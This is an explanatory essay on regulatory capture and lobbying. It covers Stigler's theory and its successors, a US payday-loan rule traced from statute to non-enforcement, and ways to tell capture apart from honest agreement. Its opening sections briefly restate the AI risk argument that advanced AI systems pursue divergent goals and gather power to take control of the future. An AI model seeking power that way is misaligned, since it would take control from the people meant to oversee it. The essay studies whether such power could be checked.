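# Regulatory capture and lobbying: how often outside checks on large firms have held, and what that implies for AI companies

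## External checks on firms, and what counts as failure

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulated industry turns its regulator away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. George Stigler established the idea in economics in 1971, when he asked why regulation persists where it fails to achieve the purpose for which governments created it. His answer, as summarised by ProMarket, the publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, was that the regulated firms' self-interest also drives what regulators do. Like regulators, courts, legislatures, competitors, voters and the press can restrain a company, and any of these checks can fail, through capture or for another reason. How often they have held matters to economists and lawyers, and lately to people debating whether anyone could restrain an organisation that runs highly capable AI.

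### Why no firm has grown without limit

No company has grown to the point where nothing could stop it, even though large firms can do things no person can, such as design an airliner. They also reinvest their profits, hire better people and revise their methods. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than current human groups. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* places corporations closer to that than to any other kind of superintelligence he distinguishes.

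*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses corporations to raise an objection. The basic case holds that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, that these goals will differ from human ones, and that the systems will gather enough power to take control of the future. AI Impacts replaced "AI system" with "corporation" and found that most of the argument still applied. Corporations pursue goals, their goals diverge from those of humanity, and they seek power. They cause real trouble, but people and organised groups have kept it more or less under control. One can reply that corporations consist of humans, or lack the intelligence or coherence to do worse. AI Impacts accepts that such a reply may be right, but says the original argument then has to include it.

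Large firms may have stayed within bounds because of internal limits or external checks. An internal limit is a cost or weakness inside an organisation, such as poor coordination, that stops it growing or improving whatever outsiders do. An external check is a body or force outside the firm that can stop or reverse what it does. If internal limits were the main restraint, a long list of captured regulators would be bad news for consumers but little evidence about runaway power, since the firms would have stalled anyway. If external checks were the main restraint, the same list gives a rough idea of how often they fail. And if regulators often gave way while firms still stayed within bounds, something other than regulators must have restrained them.

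Economists have had an account of the internal limits on firm size since 1937, when Ronald Coase asked why one big firm does not carry on all production. Dourado sets out the reasoning in *The Nature of the Firm*. Buying on the market has costs because a buyer must find out prices and negotiate contracts that cover every contingency. Firms exist because directing people inside an organisation can be cheaper. If it were always cheaper, firms would absorb the whole economy, so some opposing cost must rise as a firm expands. Communication is an obvious candidate, since ten employees form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand form 499,500.

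The growth of real companies is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it. Zhang, Kempes and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies*, fitted growth curves to 31,553 companies listed in the United States between 1950 and 2018, and to 3,160 Chinese ones. In the US data, net income rises with assets to the power of about 0.85, so a firm with twice the assets earns about 1.8 times as much. Liabilities stay roughly in proportion to assets. A firm's percentage growth therefore falls as it gets bigger, and a firm a hundred times larger than another grows at about half the rate. Large firms still keep growing, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of a maximum size like that of a mammal, which stops growing when upkeep uses all the energy it takes in. They leave open whether the slowdown comes from the internal structure of firms, competition,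 or the finite size of the market.

Short corporate lives are weaker evidence of a limit on firm size than they seem, because a firm that is absorbed into a larger one has not run into such a limit. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 listed North American firms and estimated that half of any group disappears within about a decade, whatever their age. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the disappearances, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%.

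Large firms as a group have gained ground. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax records to reconstruct the size distribution of US businesses over a century. It reports that the top 1% of corporations held 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and later 97%, while the share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. These figures rule out the idea that large firms as a group inevitably lose ground because of their size, though they do not show any single company growing without limit, because the membership of those groups changes. Government expanded over much the same period, from 10 federal agencies with 15,000 workers by the 1900s to 117 with 1.4 million in 2019, according to ProMarket.

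None of this separates internal limits from external checks, and both may operate together. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who supposes that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks, diminishing returns and "counter-reactions", and so level off instead of exploding. Bottlenecks and diminishing returns can arise inside a firm, but counter-reactions come from other people, so judging how much they contribute requires examining the external checks themselves.

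### What each check can do

A regulator has the most direct powers. Depending on its statute, it can refuse a licence, demand records, order a recall, impose a fine or close a plant. The legislature can go further by banning or taxing a product, breaking up a company or creating a new agency, but it acts slowly and has many other issues to deal with. It also sets the regulator's powers and often its budget, so a firm that cannot influence the regulator can lobby the legislature instead.

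Courts can order a firm to stop, make it pay damages and, in criminal cases, send its executives to prison. Executives who are personally liable may refuse to take a risk that would benefit the company. Courts can also help firms. They review how agencies carry out rules, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulation 101* explains, and a company can ask them to strike a rule down.

Competitors check a firm by taking its customers and staff. This works well when customers can see the harm and switch to another firm, but hardly at all when the conduct is profitable for every firm in the market and harms people who are not customers. Voters can replace legislators who protect a company, but only at elections, where one vote has to cover every issue. The press can check a firm only by prompting others to act, because it cannot compel anyone.

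The state's control of force backs all of these checks. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an extreme example: governments would not let a large corporation keep its own nuclear arsenal, though some corporations might plausibly keep one if they could. Nobody counts this as a regulatory success, because no company has ever tried to keep one.

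### One rule from statute to enforcement

A regulator acts on a firm through a series of steps, and the firm can intervene at each one. The US rule on payday loans went through nearly all of these steps. Payday loans are small, expensive loans that the borrower repays from the next pay cheque, often by letting the lender debit a bank account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, issued the rule in October 2017.

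The first step is the statute. Congress delegates authority to an agency by law, and the Administrative Procedure Act applies where that law doesn't specify procedures, according to LSU Law Library's *Administrative Law*. The payday rule, for example, drew on the CFPB's authority over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. At this stage a firm lobbies over how broad the authority will be, who will be exempt and how the agency will be funded, and favorable wording in the statute can spare the firm all later fights.

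The next stage is rule-making. ATF's *Federal Rulemaking Process*, a guide from the US firearms and explosives bureau, lists the steps: the agency drafts a rule and approves it internally, a White House office reviews it, and the agency publishes the proposal. For the costliest rules, the agency also had to show that the benefits justified the costs, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021), which briefs the US Congress. At the time, the White House review did not cover independent regulatory agencies such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. After publication, anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2014) explains that the agency must review the comments and may change the proposal in response. Companies can meet officials before a draft exists, supply the cost figures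 that the analysis depends on, and submit comments with a lawsuit already in mind.

An agency must follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to issue one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. A firm that has lost can therefore wait for new leadership and try again. The 2017 rule required underwriting, a check before the loan on whether the borrower could repay it, and stopped lenders from debiting an account again after two failed attempts unless the borrower gave fresh permission. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group that favoured the rule, the CFPB dropped the underwriting part before it took effect, under Kathy Kraninger, a director appointed by President Trump.

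Companies can challenge a rule in court before it takes effect, and the lawsuit can delay the rule for years even if they lose. Trade groups for payday lenders sued over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's payday lending rule. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld the payment provisions, but the rule still took nearly eight years to reach its starting date. American Banker's *CFPB will not enforce payday lending rule* attributes the delay largely to the litigation.

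The next checks are supervision, in which examiners inspect a firm's records and practices, and enforcement, in which the agency penalises violations. A firm can dispute an examiner's findings, negotiate a settlement, appeal against a penalty, or persuade the agency's leaders to focus on other matters. The payment provisions were due to start on March 30, 2025. Two days earlier, the CFPB announced that it would not prioritise supervision or enforcement of penalties under them. It said that it wanted to keep its resources for pressing threats to consumers, particularly servicemen and veterans, and that it was considering a proposal to narrow the rule. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB will not enforce small-dollar rule* (2025) reported the announcement to bankers the same day. The rule remained law, but lenders had little reason to expect penalties for breaking it.

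The episode shows that a rule can survive Congress, the comment period and the courts and still have almost no effect on the firms it covers. It does not by itself establish capture, because a change of administration can produce that result without lenders' involvement.

### Who knows what

Voters choose legislators, legislators give authority to a regulatory agency, the agency's leaders instruct its examiners, and the examiners deal with the firm. Economists call this delegation, in which one party gives a task to another that has more time or expertise, and then has trouble telling whether the other did it well.

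Information about a firm's conduct is lost at each step between the firm and the public. Suppose a lender keeps debiting accounts that it knows to be empty. Its system logs every attempt, but an examiner sees only the accounts she thinks to ask for. Her agency's director reads a summary of several such examinations. A congressional committee hears occasionally from the director and more often from the lender's lobbyists. A voter may know one neighbour who lost money to bank fees. Even if everyone in this chain is diligent and honest, the firm can still know the most about what it is doing and what it would cost to stop.

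A firm's information advantage has limits. A regulator that examines fifty lenders can know more about the market than any one of them. A competitor understands the business just as well, although it will keep quiet about a practice it shares. An employee can let voters know what the firm knows by talking to a journalist. Still, an agency that wants a workable rule usually has to ask the industry how the business works, so frequent contact between them is poor evidence of capture.

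### Held, restored late, failed

Comparing cases requires a fixed test of success. A case qualifies if a firm wanted to start or continue doing something and an external check had the authority to block it. The check held if it stopped the conduct before most of the harm occurred, was restored late if it stopped the conduct only after that point, and failed if it never stopped the conduct.

People can dispute both the date used to judge a check and the harm it was meant to prevent. As of March 28, 2025, the CFPB's check on repeated debits had failed, because the agency had the authority to act but had announced that it would not prioritize using it. If the agency later enforced the rule vigorously, the outcome would change to "restored late". A lender who thinks the rule mostly cuts off credit to people who need it would not accept that there was much harm to prevent.

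A check that does not hold may have broken down in any of five ways.

| The check was | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody had authority over the conduct | In 1937 a US company could sell a new medicine without testing its safety, and Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people. |
| Underfunded | The authority existed, but not the staff to use it | After Congress cut its budget in the 2010s, the US tax agency audited a much smaller share of large corporations. |
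| Evaded | The firm hid the conduct or moved it out of reach | Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to limit their emissions fully only during official tests. |
| Captured | The industry turned the check to its own ends | The Interstate Commerce Commission restricted entry into US trucking for decades, and established truckers fought to keep the restrictions. |
| Overruled | Politicians or their appointees reversed the check | The CFPB dropped the underwriting half of the payday rule under a new director. |

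The test requires that somebody had authority to refuse, so it is hard to apply where a check was absent. The solution is to specify which check is being judged. No regulator could have required the elixir's maker to test for safety in 1937, so no regulator failed by not requiring it. Congress could have passed a law requiring tests but did so only in 1938, after the deaths, so it counts as a check restored late.

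The categories also overlap. An industry that cannot capture an agency may persuade legislators to cut its budget, and an observer who sees only the staff shortage will blame a lack of money. Finding out which happened matters because the remedies differ. A larger budget helps an agency that lacks inspectors, but it may pay for a captured agency to enforce more thoroughly the rules that the industry wanted.

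## Why an industry can win control of its regulator: the theory from Stigler onward

Long before economists had a theory of why, scholars complained that regulators served the firms they regulated. Many of the early complaints concerned the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the commission had lost other backers, had come to rely on the railroads for political support, and favoured them in its decisions in return. In 1955, Marver Bernstein described a life cycle that he thought regulatory commissions tended to follow. A new agency confronts the industry with public support. The public then loses interest, the staff settle into getting along with the firms they deal with every day, and eventually the agency mostly protects those firms. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued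 in the 1960s that the railroads had themselves wanted federal regulation, because their private agreements to hold rates up kept collapsing.

These accounts did not explain why shippers and passengers, who far outnumber the owners of railroads, don't vote such an arrangement down. Mancur Olson supplied much of the answer in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest do not automatically act on it, because each of them benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, and so is tempted to leave the work to others. Economists call this free riding. A small group whose members all have a lot at stake overcomes the temptation more easily than a large one. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit Stigler with applying this kind of reasoning to regulation, which gave later research a theoretical foundation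 that the earlier complaints had mostly lacked.

### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. The state can offer industries its power to coerce, which no private firm has. *The theory of economic regulation* lists four ways an industry might want the state to use that power.

The most obvious benefit an industry can seek from government is a cash subsidy. US airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies by 1968, some of it paid even when they carried no mail. But cash attracts newcomers who claim a share, so an industry with political power usually asks for something else. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. He reckoned that the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash if refiners had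 not had to split it with every new refinery.

An industry can also ask the state to keep rivals out, and Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will do so. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which regulated US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since it was created in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 17,000 in 1955, while the freight they hauled grew immensely. Would-be truckers were still filing more than 5,000 applications a year when Stigler wrote.

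His third category covers products that compete with the industry's own or that customers use alongside them. Butter producers want the state to suppress margarine, and airlines want it to subsidise airports. The fourth is price-fixing, which an industry may still need after shutting out newcomers, because its existing members can compete with one another. A trucking company with a licence can buy more trucks and cut its rates unless a regulator forbids it.

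These favours come with drawbacks for the industry. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they get a larger share of the benefits than efficiency would justify. The original oil quotas, for example, gave the smallest refineries 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest 3.8%. Official procedure also adds costs, and Stigler cites an estimate that federal review raised the price of gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6%. Regulation also gives outsiders a say in the industry's decisions, as when towns fight to keep an unprofitable railway line open.

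### Ten firms against fifty million buyers

A small group can outbid a large one when each of its members has much more at stake. Suppose a rule raises the price of a household product, moving $500 million a year from 50 million buyers to the ten firms that make it. Each buyer loses $10 a year and each firm gains $50 million.

A buyer who wanted to fight the rule would first have to learn that it exists, which could easily take more than $10 worth of time. She would then have one vote among millions. But a firm that spends $1 million on lobbying breaks even if the campaign raises the chance of keeping the rule for another year by only two percentage points, because 2% of $50 million is $1 million, and it profits if the increase is any larger.

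If each buyer gave $1, they would raise $50 million, enough to outspend the firms. But a buyer who gives nothing still gets the lower price if the campaign succeeds, and nobody will notice that she didn't pay. Ten firms can easily see which of them hasn't contributed, and each has enough at stake to pay for a campaign alone.

How strongly buyers resist a regulation depends more on how the loss is divided among them than on how many there are. Suppose instead that one supermarket chain buys a fifth of the product and cannot pass the cost on to its customers. It would lose $100 million a year, twice what any single firm gains, and it probably already employs lobbyists. Stigler expected much stiffer resistance to regulation when the losses fall on large buyers like this one.

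Stigler also argued that if a legislator protects buyers by denying ten large industries their favours, all ten will work to replace her, while the people who dislike each favour are scattered and care more about other things. A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can supply both through donations, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. He guessed that this helps to explain why so many politicians are lawyers, since a company can legitimately hire a congressman's law firm but would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor.

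### Two tests, and what they could not rule out

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. Trucks competed best over short distances, so he expected railroads to press for tight limits where the average rail haul was short. He expected looser limits where farms had many trucks and where good roads could bear the weight. For four-wheel trucks in 48 states, all three predictions held, and together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits. Limits were about 2,900 pounds higher for each additional 100 miles of average rail haul. The results for six-wheel trucks were weaker. The same factors accounted for about a quarter of the variation, and the estimated effect of road quality was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

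Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, offer an innocent explanation. A thinly populated state needs long rail hauls, but it also has fewer people on its roads for a heavy truck to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about safety might allow heavier trucks there. Stigler's figures fit both this explanation and pressure by the railroads. But population density can't explain one of his individual cases. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

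His second test used occupational licensing, which makes it a crime to practise a trade without the state's permission. He looked at 11 occupations, from barbers to physicians, and asked whether states licensed them earlier where their members were more numerous and more concentrated in large cities, since people who live near one another can organise more easily. Only nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, though all nine were in the direction he expected. States where the share of physicians in large cities was ten percentage points higher tended to license them about 2.4 years earlier. Stigler called the results "not robust", and for embalmers the two factors together explained less than 1% of the variation in licensing dates.

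Stigler found somewhat more support for the theory when he compared occupations. Businesses that employ members of an occupation have a reason to oppose licensing, because it raises the wages they pay. In 1960, about 40% of the members of licensed professions were employees, compared with nearly 90% in unlicensed ones. Members of licensed professions also earned more, but this is weak evidence, because licensing should itself raise earnings by keeping out competitors. Stigler had to assume that the gap existed before licensing did.

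Here too Carrigan and Coglianese offer an explanation that doesn't involve capture. If licensing protects clients who cannot judge a practitioner's skill, it does the most good where there are many practitioners and many clients, and a public-spirited legislature would have introduced it there first. They add that Stigler assumed that private and public interests conflict without showing that they do. A licence might serve both by raising doctors' incomes and keeping out quacks.

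This is little evidence for such a broad claim. Stigler wrote that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal rules from 2009 to 2012, calls the claim false, "even a kind of fairy tale". In an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, he cites a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. Car makers strenuously opposed the rule, which officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein had some involvement in the rules he cites, so he is hardly neutral about the motives behind them. He also picked his examples, as Stigler did, so although they refute a universal law, they can't be used to estimate how often industries win.

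Carrigan and Coglianese agree that business has no "iron-clad grip" on regulation, since it often fights costly rules and loses. But they think it is somewhat unfair to treat Stigler's strongest sentence as his whole view. He also wrote that a large industry will not always get what it wants, and his tests measured degrees of influence. In his truck study, he checked whether weight limits were lower in states where trucks threatened railroads more, not whether any state had banned trucks.

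### Peltzman's regulator stops short of the monopoly price

Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at the University of Chicago, began *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) by turning Stigler's argument into mathematics. He showed that even if politicians sell regulation to the highest bidder, the winner does not necessarily receive everything the state can extract from the losers.

In his first model, a regulator picks *n* people to benefit out of *N* voters and taxes the rest. The regulator's majority is

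M = n·f − (N − n)·h

where *f* is the net probability that someone who gains will support the regulator and *h* the net probability that someone who pays will oppose. The first of these depends on the gain per person,

g = (T − K − C(n)) / n

where *T* is the total transfer, *K* is what the winners spend on calming the opposition, and *C(n)* is the cost of organising themselves. In the invented example, *T* is $500 million. If the ten firms spend $50 million on campaigning and organising, each is left with $45 million. If the same amount had to be shared among 10,000 small producers, each would get $45,000, and probably less, since they would be harder to organise. The regulator would have more supporters, but each would have less reason to turn out.

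Peltzman confirmed that voters' ignorance favours small winning groups, because people who don't notice a small loss don't punish anyone for it. He was less sure of Stigler's argument about organising costs. When organising becomes more expensive, the winners benefit from spending less on calming the opposition. The regulator may then do better to reduce the number of opponents by letting more people into the winning group.

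His second model concerns prices and supplies his best-known result. The regulator now seeks to maximise political support M(p, π), where *p* is the regulated price and π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because buyers object, and it rises with profit, because the industry rewards officials who allow it. Profit itself depends on the price. It climbs as the price rises above cost, peaks at the monopoly price, and then falls as too many buyers give up the product. A small increase in the price therefore changes support by

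dM/dp = ∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) × π′(p)

The first term is the support lost from buyers, and it is negative. The second is the support gained from the industry through extra profit. At the monopoly price, profit has reached its peak, so π′(p) is zero and the second term disappears. Only the loss of support remains, which means that a regulator who has set the monopoly price can always gain by lowering it a little. Support is greatest where the two terms cancel out:

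π′(p) = −(∂M/∂p) / (∂M/∂π)

The right-hand side is positive because its numerator and denominator have opposite signs. A price slightly higher than the one the regulator chooses would therefore increase profit, which is true only below the monopoly price.

Suppose, for example, that buyers take 100 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars, and that each unit costs $20 to make. Profit is (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*), which peaks at a price of $60, where the industry sells 40 units and earns $1,600. Cutting the price to $59 reduces profit by $1 but saves buyers about $40, so even a regulator who cares very little about buyers would make the cut.

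How far the price falls depends on how much profit the regulator would sacrifice to lower it by $1. The table's last column shows the buyers' surplus, which is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

| Profit given up for $1 off the price | Price chosen | Industry's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 | $1,600 | $800 |
| $20 | $50 | $1,500 | $1,250 |
| $40 | $40 | $1,200 | $1,800 |
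| $80 | $20 | $0 | $3,200 |

The regulator in the second row still leans heavily towards the industry. At a price of $50, buyers take 50 units, so cutting the price by another dollar would save them about $50, but the regulator gives that saving only as much weight as $20 of industry profit. So a price below the monopoly level is poor evidence that a regulator is independent.

Peltzman also predicted from the model that regulation would be more attractive in industries that would otherwise be monopolies or highly competitive than in those in between, because the regulator gains most by moving a price a long way. This may explain why governments regulated trucking and taxis as well as railroads and telephones. He predicted that regulators would lean towards producers in a depression and towards consumers in a boom. He also predicted that they would overcharge some customers in order to undercharge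 others, particularly those who are expensive to serve, because opposition from each group counts.

Peltzman checked this last prediction against air fares on 29 US routes. Short flights cost airlines more per mile than long ones. If airlines were simply maximising profit, their markup should rise with distance as competition from cars and trains weakens, then level off at about 600 miles, where little of that competition remains. If the regulator was shielding short-haul passengers, the markup should keep rising beyond that point. In data for 1968 the markup rose at the same rate on both sides of 600 miles, as Peltzman's theory predicted. He also reported that the pattern had vanished by 1974, because the Civil Aeronautics Board had begun to base fares on costs, and admitted that his model offered no insight into that change.

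### Becker on waste

Moving money through regulation usually destroys some of it. In the table, raising the price from $20 to $40 gives the industry $1,200 and costs the buyers $1,400, or about $1.17 for each dollar the industry gains. Going from $40 to $60 gives the industry another $400 and costs the buyers another $1,000, or $2.50 for each dollar gained. The difference is waste, which economists call deadweight loss. It comes from purchases that would have benefited both sides but don't happen at the higher price.

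Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, made this waste central to his 1983 theory of competing pressure groups. One group seeks a subsidy, another pays for it, and both spend time and money on political pressure. The size of the subsidy depends on how much pressure each group applies compared with the other. As the subsidy grows, waste makes each extra dollar of it cost the payers more, so they have more reason to resist. Waste also leaves less for the recipients, so they have less reason to push. The subsidy stops growing when the two pressures balance.

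Becker's theory implies that a powerful group should do better by taking money efficiently than wastefully. It also explains how self-interested lobbying can produce useful regulation. If a pollution rule costs a factory $100 million and saves its neighbours $300 million, the neighbours can justify spending up to three times as much on lobbying as the factory can. The theory can therefore account for both governments that correct market failures and governments that favour the powerful.

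*Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium* (2008), a study of farm policy, divides theories like Becker's into two parts. One covers the causes of policy, such as how well a group controls free riding among its members, and the other covers its consequences, which depend on how strongly supply and demand respond to price. If buyers cut back sharply when a product becomes more expensive, raising its price is a wasteful way to enrich producers. Buyers of farm products don't cut back sharply, and governments have long propped up farm prices. Peltzman's model yields a similar prediction, and he thought agriculture fitted it. He found the protection of airlines, railroads, trucking and taxis "obviously troublesome" for it, because costs in those industries do not rise with output, and that should have tilted regulators towards consumers.

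Becker's limit works only if the people who bear the cost can exert pressure. Suppose the rule in the earlier example costs the 50 million buyers $600 million a year and still gives the ten firms $500 million. Each buyer's loss rises from $10 to $12, which gives them hardly any more reason to fight the rule. The oil quotas also fit Becker's argument poorly, since on Stigler's figures they cost consumers twice what the industry would have accepted in cash. The industry had a good reason to prefer quotas, because it did not have to share the proceeds with newcomers. Waste limits transfers when the losers are organised, as a supermarket chain or a rival industry is, but it does much less to protect scattered households.

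### What a firm would pay to keep a finding quiet

Carrigan and Coglianese also object that Stigler made little distinction between legislators and agency officials. The two face different incentives, and legislators can change the officials' incentives. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built a theory of capture on this relationship in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a legislature wants good value for the public, a firm knows more about its own costs than the legislature does, and an agency has the job of finding out what the firm knows.

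Suppose a firm runs a water system that costs either $60 million or $100 million a year, depending on local conditions. The legislature can audit the firm's spending but can't tell how much of it was necessary. It wants the water to keep flowing in either case, so it offers a fixed payment of $100 million. If conditions are easy, the firm spends $60 million and keeps $40 million. Economists call that $40 million a rent, meaning profit above what the firm would earn if it faced competition or if the legislature knew how much the work had to cost.

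The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that conditions are easy. It can hide this proof but cannot forge it. If it reports the proof, the legislature cuts the payment to $60 million and the firm loses its rent, so the firm would give up to $40 million to keep the finding quiet. Instead of cash, it can offer an official a well-paid job later or simply avoid making trouble for the agency. Such favours usually cost the firm more than they are worth to the officials. If they are worth half what they cost, the most the firm can offer is worth $20 million to the officials.

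The legislature can prevent this deal in two ways. It can reward the agency for disclosure, but the reward has to be worth at least $20 million, or the agency will gain more by staying silent. It can also shrink the rent, for example by replacing the fixed payment with $25 million plus three-quarters of whatever the firm spends. A firm that needs $100 million still receives $100 million, but a firm that needs only $60 million now receives $70 million. Its rent falls from $40 million to $10 million, and the favours it can offer are worth at most $5 million, so a much smaller reward will keep the agency honest.

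But the new contract weakens the firm's reason to be efficient, because the firm now keeps 25 cents of each dollar it saves instead of the whole dollar it kept under the fixed payment. Laffont and Tirole call such a contract a low-powered incentive scheme, and they conclude that the threat of capture by producers pushes a legislature towards one. More generally, the legislature guards against capture by reducing what interest groups stand to gain or lose from the agency's decisions. If groups of customers might press for special rates, for example, the legislature may order the firm to charge everyone the same price. These protections have a downside for the public even when nobody ever offers the agency a favour, because the firm runs less efficiently and the agency has less discretion.

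In a working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making*, Laffont and Tirole also depart from Stigler's picture of an auction by denying that the group willing to pay the most simply captures the agency. In their theory, a group has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature ignorant. The water company gains by hiding a finding, so the legislature has to spend money or accept inefficiency to stop it. Customers who want the finding published need no special influence, because the legislature already wants it published too.

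All of this depends on a legislature that wants to protect the public. In Stigler's account, legislators themselves sell favorable regulation, so they would not want to reward an agency for exposing a firm that funds their campaigns. Paying the agency more for disclosure or offering firms less generous contracts might help where an industry has won over only the agency, but these remedies are of little use where it has also won over the legislators who would have to adopt them.

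Both theories also assume that officials respond mainly to personal or political gain. Carrigan and Coglianese note that some people join an agency because they believe in its mission, and that such officials can behave in ways that resemble capture. For example, an agency with few inspectors might sensibly go easy on established firms with a good record and concentrate on newcomers, but it would appear to favour incumbents to an outsider who counted inspections.

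### Why industries so often oppose regulation

Stigler's theory is weakest at explaining why governments create and abolish regulation. It implies that industries should usually welcome regulation, since they acquire it for their own benefit. But Peltzman, in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, wrote that too much regulation has begun against the industry's wishes for this to be true. Companies resisted the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labour laws of the 1930s, and the social regulation of the 1970s. Peltzman concluded that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins and ends.

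The theory also did not predict deregulation. Within a few years of Stigler's article, Congress had begun to dismantle the controls on airlines and trucking, which he had used as examples. Peltzman had seen an earlier attempt fail in the way the theory would predict. In 1971 he was on the staff of the president's economic advisers and served on a committee that was planning to open trucking and the railroads to more competition. Truckers and their union, the Teamsters, lobbied hard against the plan, while the railroads and shippers who stood to gain did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the committee that most representatives had truckers and a Teamsters branch in their districts, and the plan died. As president a few years later, Ford made the same reform a priority.

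Peltzman thinks the circumstances had changed more than the man had. Inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the government was covering the losses of bankrupt railroads. This is plausible, but it explains the reversal in hindsight. Even with his 1976 model, no one in 1971 could have predicted when the reversal would happen.

He also explains why industries fight new regulation and then defend it. Companies spend years learning how to deal with a particular set of institutions. Creating a new agency or abolishing an old one makes that knowledge worthless, so companies tend to prefer whatever already exists. Once a new agency is in place, they start learning how to deal with it, and they have far more reason than the public to keep learning.

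Susan Dudley, who ran the White House review office before Sunstein, argues in the same collection by Lancieri and colleagues that the theory does not always predict when governments will regulate but still often explains the form that regulation takes. When a company can no longer prevent a rule, it tries to get the version that suits it best. Dudley suggests that this may be why car makers stood beside President Obama in 2009 to endorse tighter national fuel-economy standards, which spared them from differing state rules and put foreign competitors at a disadvantage. An industry's initial opposition is therefore weak evidence that the regulator will stay independent, because firms that failed to stop a rule can still try to influence its details.

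## Capture told apart from lobbying, corruption and honest agreement

Lobbying means trying to influence officials through argument, information, access or political support, as when a company tries to change the details of a rule it could not stop. It is usually legal, often fails and sometimes improves the rule. Corruption, such as paying an inspector to ignore a faulty boiler, is a crime, but one bribe need not change how an agency treats a whole industry. An agency may also do what an industry wants because the industry is right. All three can look like capture to an outsider who sees officials meet executives and then make a decision the executives like.

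### Broad and narrow definitions

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished two meanings of capture in a 2006 review of the research. Broadly, capture is the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, including taxes and foreign policy. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. The broad meaning covers nearly all successful lobbying, even a patients' campaign that gets a useful drug approved sooner. The narrow one excludes much of what Stigler studied, because truckers were not monopolists and state legislatures set truck weight limits, not agencies.

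Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer a definition that falls between the two. An industry has captured regulation if, by its own intent and action, it consistently or repeatedly turns that regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The definition covers laws as well as agency decisions, and competitive industries as well as monopolies. They add that a labour union or an activist group could capture a regulator too. Influence that leaves the public no worse off does not count, nor does a windfall the industry did nothing to obtain.

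### What an accuser has to prove

Suppose an agency proposes limiting a solvent in factory air to 10 parts per million, then adopts a limit of 50 after a year of meetings with manufacturers. Carpenter and Moss would ask anyone who calls this capture to prove three things.

The accuser must first state what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong. She might argue that the law told the agency to prevent nerve damage and that the best studies found damage above 10 parts per million. A critic could reply that the law also told the agency to consider cost, and that few factories could afford to meet that limit. Carpenter and Moss do not say how to settle such a dispute. Some people would judge the public interest by what voters and their representatives have repeatedly chosen, and others by an economist's estimate of costs and benefits.

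Agreement on the public interest can be hard to find. An essay in ProMarket notes that in fields such as corporate law and intellectual property, several parties can plausibly claim to represent it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews what regulation of general-purpose AI should aim for, and got 14 different goals.

Next, she must show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry. The change from 10 to 50 helped the manufacturers. But if a better study published during the year found no harm below 50, the agency also moved towards the public interest.

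Finally, she must show that the manufacturers intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. A list of meetings would not prove this. An internal plan to raise the limit would be much stronger evidence, especially if the figure of 50 first appeared in the manufacturers' submission. She would also have to consider other causes, such as a new administration or a union that feared factory closures. Even then she would have explained only one decision, so she would need to look for the same pattern in others.

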